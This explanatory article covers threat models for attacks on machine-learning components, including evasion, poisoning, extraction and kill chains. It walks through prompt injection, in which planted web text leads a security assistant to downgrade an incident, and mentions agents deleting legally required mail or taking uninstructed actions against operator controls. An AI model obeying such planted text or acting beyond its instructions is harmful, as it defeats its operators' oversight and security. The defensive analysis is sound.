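# Threat modelling of attacks on machine-learning components: attacker goals, intrusion stages and robustness

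## Background: models as parts of systems, and intrusions in stages

Threat modelling means writing down who might attack a system, and how, before judging whether the system is secure. The resulting threat model states assumptions about an attacker's objective, knowledge, access and resources. Engineers draw up such models for networks and software, and researchers now do the same for machine learning, because an attacker can provoke errors in a program that learns its behaviour from data. Spam filters were an early target. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) recount in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, followed by Lowd and Meek, fooled simple filters by changing spam e-mails. Serban and colleagues also warn that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have little in common with the attackers a given system faces.

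A machine-learning component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger system. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement as a pipeline in which software collects and prepares data, the model produces an output, and a surrounding system acts on that output. For example, when a mail service screens a PDF attachment, software extracts features such as the file's length, scripts and text, and a classifier turns them into a score. The service quarantines the message if the score is above a threshold and otherwise delivers it to the recipient, where there are other defences. The PDF reader may have the latest security patches, an antivirus program scans files on the disk, and a firewall controls connections out of the network. The classifier can err by passing a malicious file (a false negative)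 or by blocking a harmless one (a false positive).

### Types of attack on a model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the main types of attack. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a model already in use gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. An attacker targeting the mail service might add innocuous content to a malicious PDF until its score drops below the threshold.

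In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data or feedback from which a model learns, so the model already contains the error when it goes into use. Mail filters are an obvious target because they keep learning from new mail. Vassilev and colleagues report several large-scale efforts, around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of e-mails to try to shift Gmail's spam classifier. Attackers can also use poisoning to make a filter useless. Nelson and colleagues designed spam full of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that trained on it began to block legitimate messages too.

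Extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs and trains a second model on these input-output pairs. Researchers got past Proofpoint's commercial mail filter by training an imitation of it and using what they learned from the imitation against the real filter.

Some attacks reveal information about a model's training data. Training lowers a model's error on the records it learns from, so an unusually low error on a record suggests that it was in the training set. Other attacks reconstruct parts of the records, which could expose customers' messages if a mail service trained its classifier on them.

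An attacker can also slow a model down with what Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack. The attacker sends inputs that defeat the optimisations the model and its hardware rely on for speed, which increases both response time and energy use.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. The attacker places instructions in text or media that the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, an assistant built into a mail program might read an incoming message that contains an instruction to forward other messages to the attacker's address.

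### Levels of attacker knowledge

A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere between the two, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training data. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, and testers assume it mainly to find out how a model performs in the worst case.

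Authors define grey-box and black-box attacks differently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) class an attack as grey-box if it uses the model's confidence scores, and as black-box only if the attacker sees just the final label. Vassilev and colleagues count both as black-box, because a score is also a model output. Anyone comparing published black-box results therefore has to check what the attacker could see.

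Keeping a model's workings secret protects it less than one might expect. An attacker can train a substitute, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial examples, and try those on the real target. Such examples often work on the target too, even when the two models are of quite different kinds. Attackers can also query the target directly, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Querying a company's mail filter this way may be difficult, because an outside sender may never learn what happened to a message. However, an attacker who opens an account with the same mail provider can send test files to it and see which ones arrive.

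### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Let *f* be a classifier and *x* an input that *f* labels correctly. An adversarial example is an altered input *x′* that satisfies two conditions:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest alteration that the test allows. The subscript *p* determines how to measure the alteration. With *p* = 0 the distance is the number of values that differ, such as altered pixels in an image. With *p* = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and with *p* = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value. Serban and colleagues express the same idea as a search for the smallest change that alters the label; an input withstands a budget of ε if that change is larger than ε. An attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label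 will do. The two are equivalent in a filter with only two labels, malicious and harmless.

Pauling and colleagues repeat Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation of why small changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of only 0.01 to each value, the total moves by 10.

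Robust accuracy follows from the definition. It is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst alteration within the budget. For *N* test inputs *x*ᵢ with true labels *y*ᵢ,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 if it fails. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 files correctly, and 400 of those 950 have an adversarial example within the budget, its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy 55%.

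Testers can seldom check every possible *x′*, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that survive. This count is an upper bound on the number of robust inputs, since a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and Tramèr and colleagues alone circumvented 13 defences. Certification methods give a lower bound, because they prove for some of the inputs that no change within the budget alters the label, and leave the rest undecided.

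A limit on how much an attacker may change an input suits images better than files. Changing the colour of a pixel always leaves a valid picture, but Rosenberg and colleagues point out that an altered malicious program must still run and still do its harm. Replacing an instruction to write a file with one to read a file changes what the program does, and nobody can say whether that change is "small". An attacker can also append a great deal of text to the end of a program file without affecting how it runs, which takes almost no effort but counts as a large alteration by most measures of distance.

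### The seven stages of an intrusion

Someone who sends a malicious attachment usually wants to reach something well beyond the mail filter. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the US defence company Lockheed Martin described the route to such a target as an intrusion kill chain. They borrowed the term from military targeting, where a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Their main example began on 3 March 2009, when the company's incident response team detected a suspicious PDF in an e-mail to five people. The e-mail appeared to come from an employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and concerned nominations to its committees. Analysts examined the file to find out what it would have done.

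1. Reconnaissance. The attacker researches and selects targets, often from public sources such as conference websites and mailing lists. Here the attacker had found a genuine nomination form on the institute's website.
2. Weaponisation. The attacker combines an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, with a program for remote access, and packs both into a file. The PDF contained an exploit for a flaw in Adobe's PDF software, the installer of a backdoor and the genuine form. Adobe had documented the flaw on 19 February but did not release a patch until 10 March.
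3. Delivery. The weapon travels to the target. Between 2004 and 2010 the Lockheed Martin team mostly saw e-mail attachments, websites and USB devices used for this. The classifier of the mail service described earlier does its work at this stage.
4. Exploitation. The attacker's code runs. Opening the PDF would have set off the exploit, which would have unpacked the installer and displayed the genuine form, so that the recipient saw what the e-mail had promised.
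5. Installation. The attacker gains a lasting foothold. The installer would have placed the backdoor in the folder of the Internet Explorer browser, under a file name that looked like an update.
6. Command and control. The compromised computer contacts a server outside the network, through which the attacker can steer it. This backdoor would have sent its signals as valid web requests.
7. Actions on objectives. Only now can the attacker go after the objective, which in the intrusions that Hutchins and colleagues studied was typically to collect data and send it out. Others may want to corrupt data, to halt a service or merely to use the machine as a stepping stone to the next one. In March 2009 the attacker never got this far.

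Because each stage depends on the ones before it, Hutchins and colleagues conclude that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Two more attempts that month support this conclusion. A second e-mail came a day later with a new subject but the same sender address, exploit and installer, and the team blocked it. A third arrived on 23 March with a PowerPoint file and an exploit for a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it in May. The attacker had changed the sender, recipients, subject and exploit, but had reused an internet address from the second attempt and the backdoor from both earlier attempts. The team stopped the message at delivery, although no patch existed yet.

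This is a single case of three failed attempts, reported by the defenders. It shows that an intrusion can fail at a stage where the attacker was careless, even if another stage is new and very good, but three e-mails are too few to show how often this happens. The conclusion also applies only to stages the attacker cannot skip. For example, an attacker who persuades an employee to give away a password may not need a malicious file.

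### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is the use of several protective layers, so that the failure of one is not enough for an attack to succeed. *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain* (Nguyen, 2017) describes the layers as overlapping but independent, and compares this defence to an artichoke, which keeps almost the same shape after losing a few leaves. The paper also proposes a separate kill chain for attacks on models.

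Hutchins and colleagues assign defences to each stage. At delivery, an alert user may notice something odd, or a filter may reject the file. At exploitation, a patch removes the flaw, and failing that, a setting called data execution prevention can disrupt the exploit. Antivirus software may then catch the installer, and the firewall may block the connection to the attacker's server. Even at the last stage, audit logs can reveal the intruder, and a honeypot, a decoy system, can draw them away from the real files. If an attacker gets a malicious PDF past the mail service's classifier, the exploit still does nothing when the recipient's PDF reader has the right patch. Without that patch, the attacker still has to get past the antivirus program and the firewall.

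How much protection several layers give depends largely on whether they are independent. A second classifier behind the first may add little, because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another. A patched PDF reader works the same way whatever score the classifier gave the file, so it fails for different reasons. A layer can also be missing in some situations. For example, an employee who opens the file on a laptop at home may be outside the company's firewall.

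Robust accuracy reflects none of this. Suppose the classifier blocks two malicious PDFs in their original form but passes them after an attacker has altered them. One reaches a patched reader and does nothing, while the other leads to the theft of a company's files. Both lower the classifier's robust accuracy by the same amount, and so does a harmless invoice that an attacker gets quarantined. The standard test measures how often an attacker with a given budget could make the model err, but not what the attacker gains from those errors.

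## What counts as an attacker's goal

Writers on machine-learning security use the word "goal" for four different things: a wrong output from a model, a breach of a security property, the defeat of the model's purpose, and whatever the attacker ultimately wants. An attack can achieve some of these without the others, and testing for one then provides little information about the rest. They are easy to treat as one because a successful attack may achieve all four.

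### Four meanings of "goal"

A wrong output is the narrowest of these meanings. It is one kind of model-level goal. A model-level goal is any change in a model's output, data or speed that an attack aims to cause, whatever the purpose. Suppose the mail service sorted attachments into invoices, advertising and malicious files. An attacker who wants a malicious PDF to reach the accounts department's folder needs the label "invoice", so the attack is targeted. An attacker who only wants the file to avoid the label "malicious" can use an untargeted attack, because either of the other labels would work.

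Security engineers usually describe a breach as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality fails when someone obtains information they have no right to, integrity when someone changes data or a system's behaviour without authority, and availability when people cannot use a service they need. A model's purpose is the reason an organisation runs it. The purpose of a mail classifier, for example, is to keep malicious files out of inboxes and let ordinary mail through. An attacker's objective is the real-world result they want, such as stolen files, money or a halted service.

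In the mail service, each of these can happen without the next. For example, an attacker adds harmless text to a malicious PDF, and the classifier wrongly gives it a low score. But the PDF contains a script, and a fixed rule quarantines any attachment that has one. The message stays in quarantine, so the wrong output doesn't lead to a breach.

A breach can leave the model working as intended. If someone extracts a copy of the classifier, the provider loses confidential information about its model, but the classifier still keeps out malicious files and delivers the rest. The copy may help the attacker later, since Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often a step towards other attacks.

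A filter can also fail without benefiting the attacker, as when it lets through a malicious PDF but the recipient's PDF reader is patched against the exploit. An attacker with an employee's password can take the company's files even if the filter labels every attachment correctly.

### Nguyen's definition by purpose

Nguyen proposes defining an attack on a model by what the model is for, because a definition based on accuracy leaves out attacks that defeat the model's purpose while its outputs are correct. The argument is about models used in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. The two definitions agree for a model that allows or drops suspicious network traffic, because errors are exactly what defeats its purpose, but they differ for a model that raises alarms for people to examine.

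Analysts check such alarms by hand, and most are false. Nguyen cites an estimate that one type of intrusion detection system raises 5 to 20 false alarms for every true one. Part of the model's purpose is to reduce the analysts' work. An attacker can defeat that purpose with real attacks that look very much like false alarms. The model flags these attacks correctly, but the analysts struggle to recognise them as real, and Nguyen expects the analysts to burn out.

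An attacker can make a model less useful even as its accuracy improves by one measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises 60 alarms a day, 10 of them real, and an analyst spends five minutes on each, or five hours in total. An attacker then adds 40 real but minor attacks a day, each of which takes half an hour to tell from a false alarm. If the model flags all 40, the share of alarms that are real rises from one in six to one in two, but the analyst's daily work grows from 5 hours to 25.

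Nguyen's example shows that accuracy is not enough to define an attack, since one coherent counterexample is sufficient for that. It does not show that attackers work this way, and Nguyen did not measure this effect on any analysts. Nguyen's other example is an attack that makes a model take much longer to reach a decision, even if the decision is correct.

Designers should state which purposes their model serves and how to protect those purposes. Organisations sometimes use a model in ways its designers did not intend, and the importance of the same performance figure can depend on the use. Most of the recent network-security models that Nguyen surveyed had an accuracy of about 98%, but an increase of 0.2% in missed attacks might matter far more for one of them than for another. A definition based on purpose still needs a way to distinguish attacks from ordinary failures, since a model can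 fail its purpose without anyone attacking it.

### Penetration without a break-in

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find out whether an attacker could. Testers usually prove success by showing, for example, a restricted file they read or an administrator's account they took over. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that this kind of evidence misses attacks that make a system misbehave without a break-in. By their definition, an attacker penetrates an AI system by getting it to behave in a way that defeats one of its operational objectives. The behaviour must be governed by AI, and the attack must be feasible under a stated threat model.

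AI-governed behaviour is anything a system does that a trained model materially shapes, such as assigning a label, writing a summary or using a software tool. An operational objective is an outcome or constraint that the system should preserve, even under attack. This objective belongs to the organisation that runs the system, not the attacker, so it is close to what Nguyen calls the model's purpose.

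Allahbakhsh and colleagues set four conditions for calling a failure a penetration:

1. A defined threat model. The tester states what access and abilities the attacker has, and what limits apply.
2. A feasible path. An attacker with those abilities could carry out the steps that influence the system. Changing a model's parameters is a valid step for someone who has broken into the place where the organisation stores them, but not for an ordinary outside user.
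3. Observable behaviour. The tester can see the AI-governed behaviour that results.
4. A violated objective. The behaviour causes, enables or materially contributes to the failure of an operational objective.

The paper later lists five conditions because it separates stating the objective from having evidence that it failed, but the substance is the same. Under these conditions, a failed purpose counts only if an attacker could have caused the failure by a route the tester can describe, a requirement that Nguyen's definition lacks.

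### The assistant that downgrades an incident

Allahbakhsh and colleagues work through the example of a language-model assistant in a security operations centre. The assistant summarises alerts and logs, looks up reports on known threats, recommends severity levels for incidents and updates tickets. It cannot take destructive actions without a person's approval, but it influences what the analysts look at because it ranks incidents and can recommend closing them. The operational objective is that no high-severity incident is downgraded, closed or left unescalated without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

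The attacker is an outsider who has no login and cannot see the assistant's instructions or change the model. However, the attacker can leave text in places the assistant will read, such as file names, e-mail headers and websites. For example, the attacker registers a domain and sets up a page that looks like a software update, with text telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives. The assistant looks up the domain while examining an alert. If this prompt injection works and the assistant follows the text as an instruction, it may give a serious incident a low severity and never pass it to an analyst.

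This attack is a penetration under the new definition because the planted text led the assistant to defeat the company's purpose in installing it. The attacker did not steal a password, run code on the company's computers or alter a database to mislead the assistant, so a tester who looks only for those things would find nothing wrong.

To test for this, the tester first runs the alert without the planted text and confirms that the assistant recommends escalation. The tester then adds the text and submits the same alert many times, because a language model's output can vary between runs. The tester records the model version, the assistant's instructions, what it retrieved, which tools it used and the final state of the ticket. The tester also decides in advance that the assistant fails if it leaves out evidence of an intrusion or recommends closure despite such evidence. A badly worded summary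 or a severity rating that an analyst merely disagrees with does not count as failure.

Suppose the assistant recommends closing an incident, but the analyst reads the logs, disagrees and escalates it anyway, so the operational objective is still met. Under the general definition, this looks like what Allahbakhsh and colleagues call behavioural susceptibility, where an attacker can influence the system but has not yet caused an objective to fail. But the failure criteria for the example count the recommendation alone as a violation. Two testers could therefore report the same trial differently, depending on whether they checked the assistant's recommendation or what happened to the incident.

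The example is a plan for a test, with no trial counts or success rates, so it shows how to apply the definition but not how often real assistants fail in this way. It also stops well before the attacker reaches the objective. A downgraded incident gives the attacker more time, but they still have to find the files and get them out.

### Hard cases

If a mail classifier quarantines a supplier's invoice because it resembles old spam, and the company pays late, nobody has attacked the system. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call this a non-security model failure, and Vassilev and colleagues also leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their taxonomy. NIST drew a similar distinction in slides on handling AI incidents, proposing one category for attacks that compromise an AI system's security properties and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response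 Road Map* reports that the agency is considering covering the two in separate parts of its guidance.

An error can move from one category to the other without any change in the model. It has a feasible path once a tester shows that an outsider can trigger it on purpose, for example by starting an e-mail thread whose wording makes every reply look like spam. "Non-security failure" therefore means only that nobody has yet shown such a path.

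A harmful action that nobody wanted is harder to classify. For example, an employee might ask a mail assistant to free up space, and it might delete messages that the company must keep by law. Neither the employee nor an attacker asked for this. The definition requires an attacker, so the deletion is not a penetration. Allahbakhsh and colleagues nevertheless list "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent acts against its operator's intentions, as an attack pathway. It fits their definition only when an attacker triggers it.

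US agencies have a separate term for cases without an attacker. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined an "SI control incident" in October 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for AI.) The term covers incidents in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it, and the agencies treat actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed. The deletion of the messages is therefore a control incident if it is significant enough, but the case of the security assistant that obeys planted text is not primarily one.

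An attacker can also cause harm they did not want. Suppose the planted text was meant to hide one alert, but the assistant closes every open ticket and the whole team notices the sudden silence. This meets all four conditions for a penetration, even though the attacker has failed. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe their definition as no broader than "adversarial success", but it covers this case because it measures damage to the defender's purpose, which can be large even when the attacker gains nothing.

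The definition is more useful when nobody knows what the attacker wants. Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for a minimum record of the attacker's role, access, capability and constraints, but not the attacker's objective. A tester can therefore establish that a penetration occurred without guessing at a motive. Investigators of a real intrusion also often have a log of what happened but no idea why. But the record can't be used to predict what the attacker would do next. Allahbakhsh and colleagues themselves praise conventional penetration testing for checking whether an attacker with given means can achieve particular objectives, and they state the attacker's objective in their own example.

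Some attackers gain access to systems to sell it. For example, an attacker might get a malicious PDF past the mail filter, install a backdoor on an employee's computer and sell the login details. The attacker's goal is money, so the sale achieves it before anyone has touched the company's files. This counts as a penetration of the mail system if the company's written objective was to keep malicious attachments out of inboxes, but not yet if the objective was to keep customer data from leaving the network, because the buyer hasn't acted.

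A seller of copies of the classifier is harder to fit under the definition. The classifier may answer all of the seller's queries as it should, so it is hard to say what behaviour the seller has induced, although the provider has clearly lost something. Stolen passwords raise the same problem if no model behaves differently as a result. Allahbakhsh and colleagues maintain that their definition fully covers conventional break-ins, because these can induce "security-relevant behavior or state changes", but the formal definition refers only to AI-governed behaviour. Testers who adopt it should also keep the older criteria, or they will miss thefts that leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

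### Whether an operational objective is precise enough to test

Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that an objective such as "the system should be safe" is too vague. An objective is testable if it specifies what must hold under attack, whether as a strict rule, a threshold, a policy or a required probability. The organisation should settle the objective before testing begins. One of their examples is a compliance assistant that must not recommend a regulated decision without citing an approved policy source. A tester can check this by reading the assistant's answers.

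Their own main example shows how much the wording matters. In one version, nobody may downgrade or close a high-severity incident without an analyst's confirmation, which can be checked in the ticket log. The longer version, which they use for the worked example, also requires "sufficient evidence", and two competent analysts might disagree about what is sufficient.

The result can also depend on how the objective is worded. Suppose the assistant wrongly downgrades a serious incident in 3 of 50 trials, without an analyst's confirmation. If the objective is that this must never happen, one such trial violates it. If the objective is to escalate at least 95% of serious incidents, the observed rate of 94% falls just short, but 50 trials are too few to show whether the assistant meets it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 17%, so the true rate could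 be above or below the permitted 5%. Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask testers to report the number of trials and the attack's success rate, and suggest that a lower success rate should be enough for a finding if the system has a lot of authority. They do not say how much lower, and they list measuring such probabilistic failures as an open problem.

The paper also treats the specification of objectives as an open problem. Objectives depend on the setting and are "partly normative", meaning they include judgements about what ought to happen. A false alarm rate that one hospital or company tolerates may be unacceptable to another. The paper calls for research into specification languages and field-specific templates that set out prohibited actions, decisions that need confirmation and information a system must not omit. Without them, testers risk mistaking ordinary imperfection for a successful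 attack.

A particular objective can be precise enough, but the general concept is not. This gives the organisation that writes the objective a good deal of influence over the result. A mail provider that promises only to block files on a published malware list will pass tests that a provider with a broader promise would fail, even if both run the same classifier. A finding of "no penetration" is therefore informative only when read with the text of the objective.

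### Goal categories in the NIST taxonomy

Official taxonomies avoid this problem by using the same categories everywhere. NIST published the current edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025 and has since corrected it. The taxonomy classifies goals by the property of the AI system that an attacker tries to violate. It lists three goals for predictive systems, such as classifiers, and a fourth for generative systems, which produce text, images or other content.

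| Goal | What the attacker does | Example in a mail service |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system | Sends files that take so long to score that mail piles up |
| Integrity violation | Makes the system perform badly at its intended task, in a way that suits the attacker | Gets a malicious PDF past the classifier |
| Privacy compromise | Obtains restricted information about the model, its training data or, in generative systems, other material it can access | Reconstructs customers' messages from the trained model |
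| Misuse enablement (generative systems only) | Gets around technical restrictions that the owner placed on the system's use | Gets a writing assistant to produce fraudulent e-mails |

"Privacy" replaces the more usual "confidentiality" because researchers use it for leaks about the model as well as leaks of its training data. The taxonomy's index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, such as a corrupted model from an outside developer. That heading describes how an attack enters the system, and the attack could serve any of the goals. One technique can also appear under several goals. For generative systems, the index lists prompt injection under all four goals.

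The definition of an integrity violation combines two of the meanings of "goal". The attacker makes the system perform badly against its intended objectives, and the resulting predictions match what the attacker wants. Whether an attack meets this definition also depends on what "the system" means, and Vassilev and colleagues sometimes use the word for the technology and sometimes for the organisation around it. If the classifier passes a malicious PDF that a separate rule then quarantines, the classifier's integrity has failed but the mail service has still worked as intended.

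The attack on the analysts' time is hard to fit into any of these categories. The alarms are correct and prompt, and no information leaks. The taxonomy defines availability as access to the AI system, which still works, although an analyst might call this an availability attack on the team. Nguyen's slow decisions, by contrast, are clearly an availability problem. An operational objective about workload would cover both, if someone had written it down before the test.

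The fixed categories are better for comparing incidents across organisations, since two companies can both report an integrity violation without first agreeing on what their systems are for. But they are much less informative about an attacker's goal. A thief who wants a company's designs and an attacker who wants to sell access might send the same altered PDF, and their attacks would differ only after it arrived. Both attacks would be recorded as integrity violations by evasion.

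## Where attacks on models fit in an intrusion

An attack on a model can be either a step in an intrusion or the goal of one. An attacker who wants a company's files may send an altered PDF that the mail classifier lets through. Someone who wants to steal the classifier's parameters, or change the messages it learns from, may first have to break into the provider's network.

These two placements call for different defences. A provider can respond to the altered PDF with a better classifier or more layers of defence behind it. Neither helps much against an intruder who has reached the computers that store the model, because that intruder can change the parameters directly instead of using an adversarial example. The provider then depends on passwords, access controls and network monitoring, regardless of the classifier's robust accuracy.

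### The same technique in either place

Knowing the technique is not enough to tell which placement an attack has. The table gives invented examples.

| Technique | The attack on the model serves an intrusion | An intrusion serves the attack on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An outsider alters a malicious PDF so that the classifier passes it | An intruder takes over a factory's cameras and alters the pictures, so that an inspection model passes faulty parts |
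| Poisoning | An outsider sends months of mail that teaches a filter to accept a certain kind of attachment, then sends a malicious one | An intruder finds the stored training messages and relabels spam as legitimate, to ruin the provider's product |
| Extraction | An outsider copies the classifier and practises on the copy before sending a malicious file | An intruder enters the network to query an internal model that outsiders cannot reach, and sells the copy |
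| Prompt injection | An outsider plants text that makes a security assistant dismiss an alert | An intruder edits an internal document so that the company's assistant gives employees false advice |

In a single incident, a break-in can make an attack on a model possible, and that attack can then help the intruder cause further damage. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), on mobile networks that control physical equipment, presents one such incident as typical. The attacker enters through ordinary office computers, moves to a server at the edge of the mobile network, stops the intrusion-detection model from detecting the intrusion, and finally disrupts the physical process.

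### A kill chain for attacks on models

Nguyen's 2017 kill chain keeps Hutchins and colleagues' seven stage names but applies them to a model in a security operations centre.

1. Reconnaissance. The attacker finds out what kind of model the target uses, whether it guards against the planned attack, and whether it resembles an open-source product that anyone can study. An insider can pass on details that sound harmless, such as the number of analysts on a shift. The attacker keeps any probing small and scattered, so that the attempts seem unrelated.
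2. Weaponisation. The attacker prepares probes, which are inputs chosen to reveal as much as possible about the model. The best ones lie close to the boundary between "attack" and "normal". That boundary moves as the defenders adjust the model, so a program alters the probes as results come in and tries to keep their number low.
3. Delivery. The attacker sends a first wave of borderline inputs. Analysts who face a stream of doubtful alarms may eventually relax the threshold, and the model then lets some real attacks through.
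4. Exploitation. The attacker uses the looser threshold to send a full set of probes and clone the model. With the clone, the attacker can try to reconstruct training data, and can predict how the real model would respond to a given attack or drift over time.
5. Installation. The attacker poisons the model with coordinated inputs, so that it learns to accept future attacks.
6. Command and control. The attacker now has a safe path past the model and sets up a hidden channel to compromised computers inside the network. This stage can draw on ordinary malware.
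7. Action. The attacker pursues the objective.

"Installation" here means training a model to learn something wrong, whereas in the original chain it means leaving a backdoor on a computer. As a result, the sixth stage requires compromised computers that none of the earlier stages provides. A poisoned detector may ignore the attacker's traffic, but the attacker still has to get an exploit to run on someone's machine. The stages up to installation make more sense as the part of a longer intrusion that gets the attacker past one layer of defence.

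The delivery stage depends on how analysts react to a wave of borderline alarms. They might relax the threshold, but they might also tighten it or block the source, and Nguyen has no observations of either. Exploitation also requires the attacker to learn the model's outputs. Senders can't normally see how suspicious a network monitor rated their traffic, so the attacker would have to infer this from which connections go through, or get help from an insider.

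To help defenders interrupt the chain, Nguyen recommends that models log who modified them, how far they have drifted and how their error rates have changed. A team could use these logs to notice gradual poisoning and restore an earlier version of the model. Ideally, the model would also indicate whether it is under attack and which stage the attacker has reached.

### The cost of copying a model

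Cloning is the stage for which Nguyen has the most evidence, all of it from experiments that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input value by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. For inputs *x*, weights *w* and constant β, the output is

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad \ln\frac{y}{1-y} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

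The attacker chooses *x* and sees *y*, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with 40 inputs has 41 unknowns, so 41 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and their copies made no errors on the test inputs.

Neural networks have many more parameters and no such simple solution. Perfectly copying a small one, with 20 hidden nodes (the units between input and output), took an average of 54,100 queries. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, fell in between. The last column of the table shows how long each attack would take if the attacker could send only 100 queries a day without being noticed, an illustrative limit.

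| Model | Queries for a perfect copy | Time at 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 | Less than a day |
| Decision tree with 49 leaves | 1,788 | 18 days |
| Decision tree with 155 leaves | 7,390 | 74 days |
| Decision tree with 318 leaves | 29,609 | 297 days |
| Neural network with 20 hidden nodes | 54,100 | 541 days |

Nguyen considers thousands of probes impractical against a monitored network. They raise the chance of detection, and the target changes while the attacker is sending them. Analysts may adjust a security model daily, so an attacker who needs 541 days would collect answers from hundreds of slightly different models. The attacker could spread the queries over 50 accounts and finish in 11 days, but the defenders might then notice 50 accounts behaving alike.

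However, the attacker may not need a perfect copy. Nguyen suggests that 90% accuracy could be enough and might take far fewer probes, but does not say how many fewer. An attacker who wants to get only one file past a filter may not need a copy at all, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent direct-query attacks typically take under 1,000 queries. But the equation for logistic regression works only if the model returns its probability. If the attacker sees only "delivered" or "quarantined", each query shows which side of the boundary an input falls on, and the attacker has to search for the boundary step by step.

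### The experiment with cats and lions

Nguyen tested part of the chain on a public demonstration of IBM's image-recognition service. Pictures of domestic cats represented normal traffic, and pictures of female lions represented attacks. Other cats, such as bobcats and cheetahs, represented attacks that share most of their features with legitimate traffic.

Nguyen trained the target model on 50 pictures of each class. The attacker, Bob, sent it six new pictures of cats and six of lions, and recorded the label and confidence score for each. Bob then set up a second model with the same IBM service, which stored these twelve pictures with the target's outputs. Given a new picture, the second model finds the most similar stored picture and reports how similar the two are. Bob multiplies that similarity by the target's confidence in the stored picture. For example, if a bobcat is 80% similar to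 a cat that the target labelled with 90% confidence, the predicted score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Bob picks the picture with the highest predicted score and sends it to the real target. If the prediction was about right, he prepares more pictures like it. If it was wrong, he adds the picture and the target's answer to his model and tries another. He ultimately wants to find pictures that the target scores at about 50%. If the defenders see enough of these "mild" attacks and adjust the model to accept them, Bob can move a little further towards lions and repeat the process.

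The experiment demonstrated the first round of probing and building a crude predictive model from the answers. Nguyen describes the second round as a procedure and does not report how often its predictions were right. Nguyen also describes the poisoning without testing it. Nobody retrained the target on Bob's pictures, no analysts relaxed a threshold, and there was no network in which to set up command and control. The paper therefore has no measured success rate for the poisoning or for the whole chain.

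The conditions also favoured Bob. The IBM service gave him a confidence score for every picture, and his model used the same underlying technology as the target. Using a picture of a bobcat in place of a real attack also made the task easier, because malicious traffic must still work after it is altered.

### The ATLAS matrix

Defenders now have a much larger vocabulary for these steps. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It adapts the form of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how attackers compromise company networks and other systems. Both have tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The ATLAS matrix has a column for each tactic, with its techniques listed underneath.

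Release 2026.07 contains 16 tactics in this order:

| Position | Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
| 2 | Resource Development | Create, buy or steal accounts, infrastructure, AI artefacts or other resources |
| 3 | Initial Access | Gain a first foothold in the system |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to the model |
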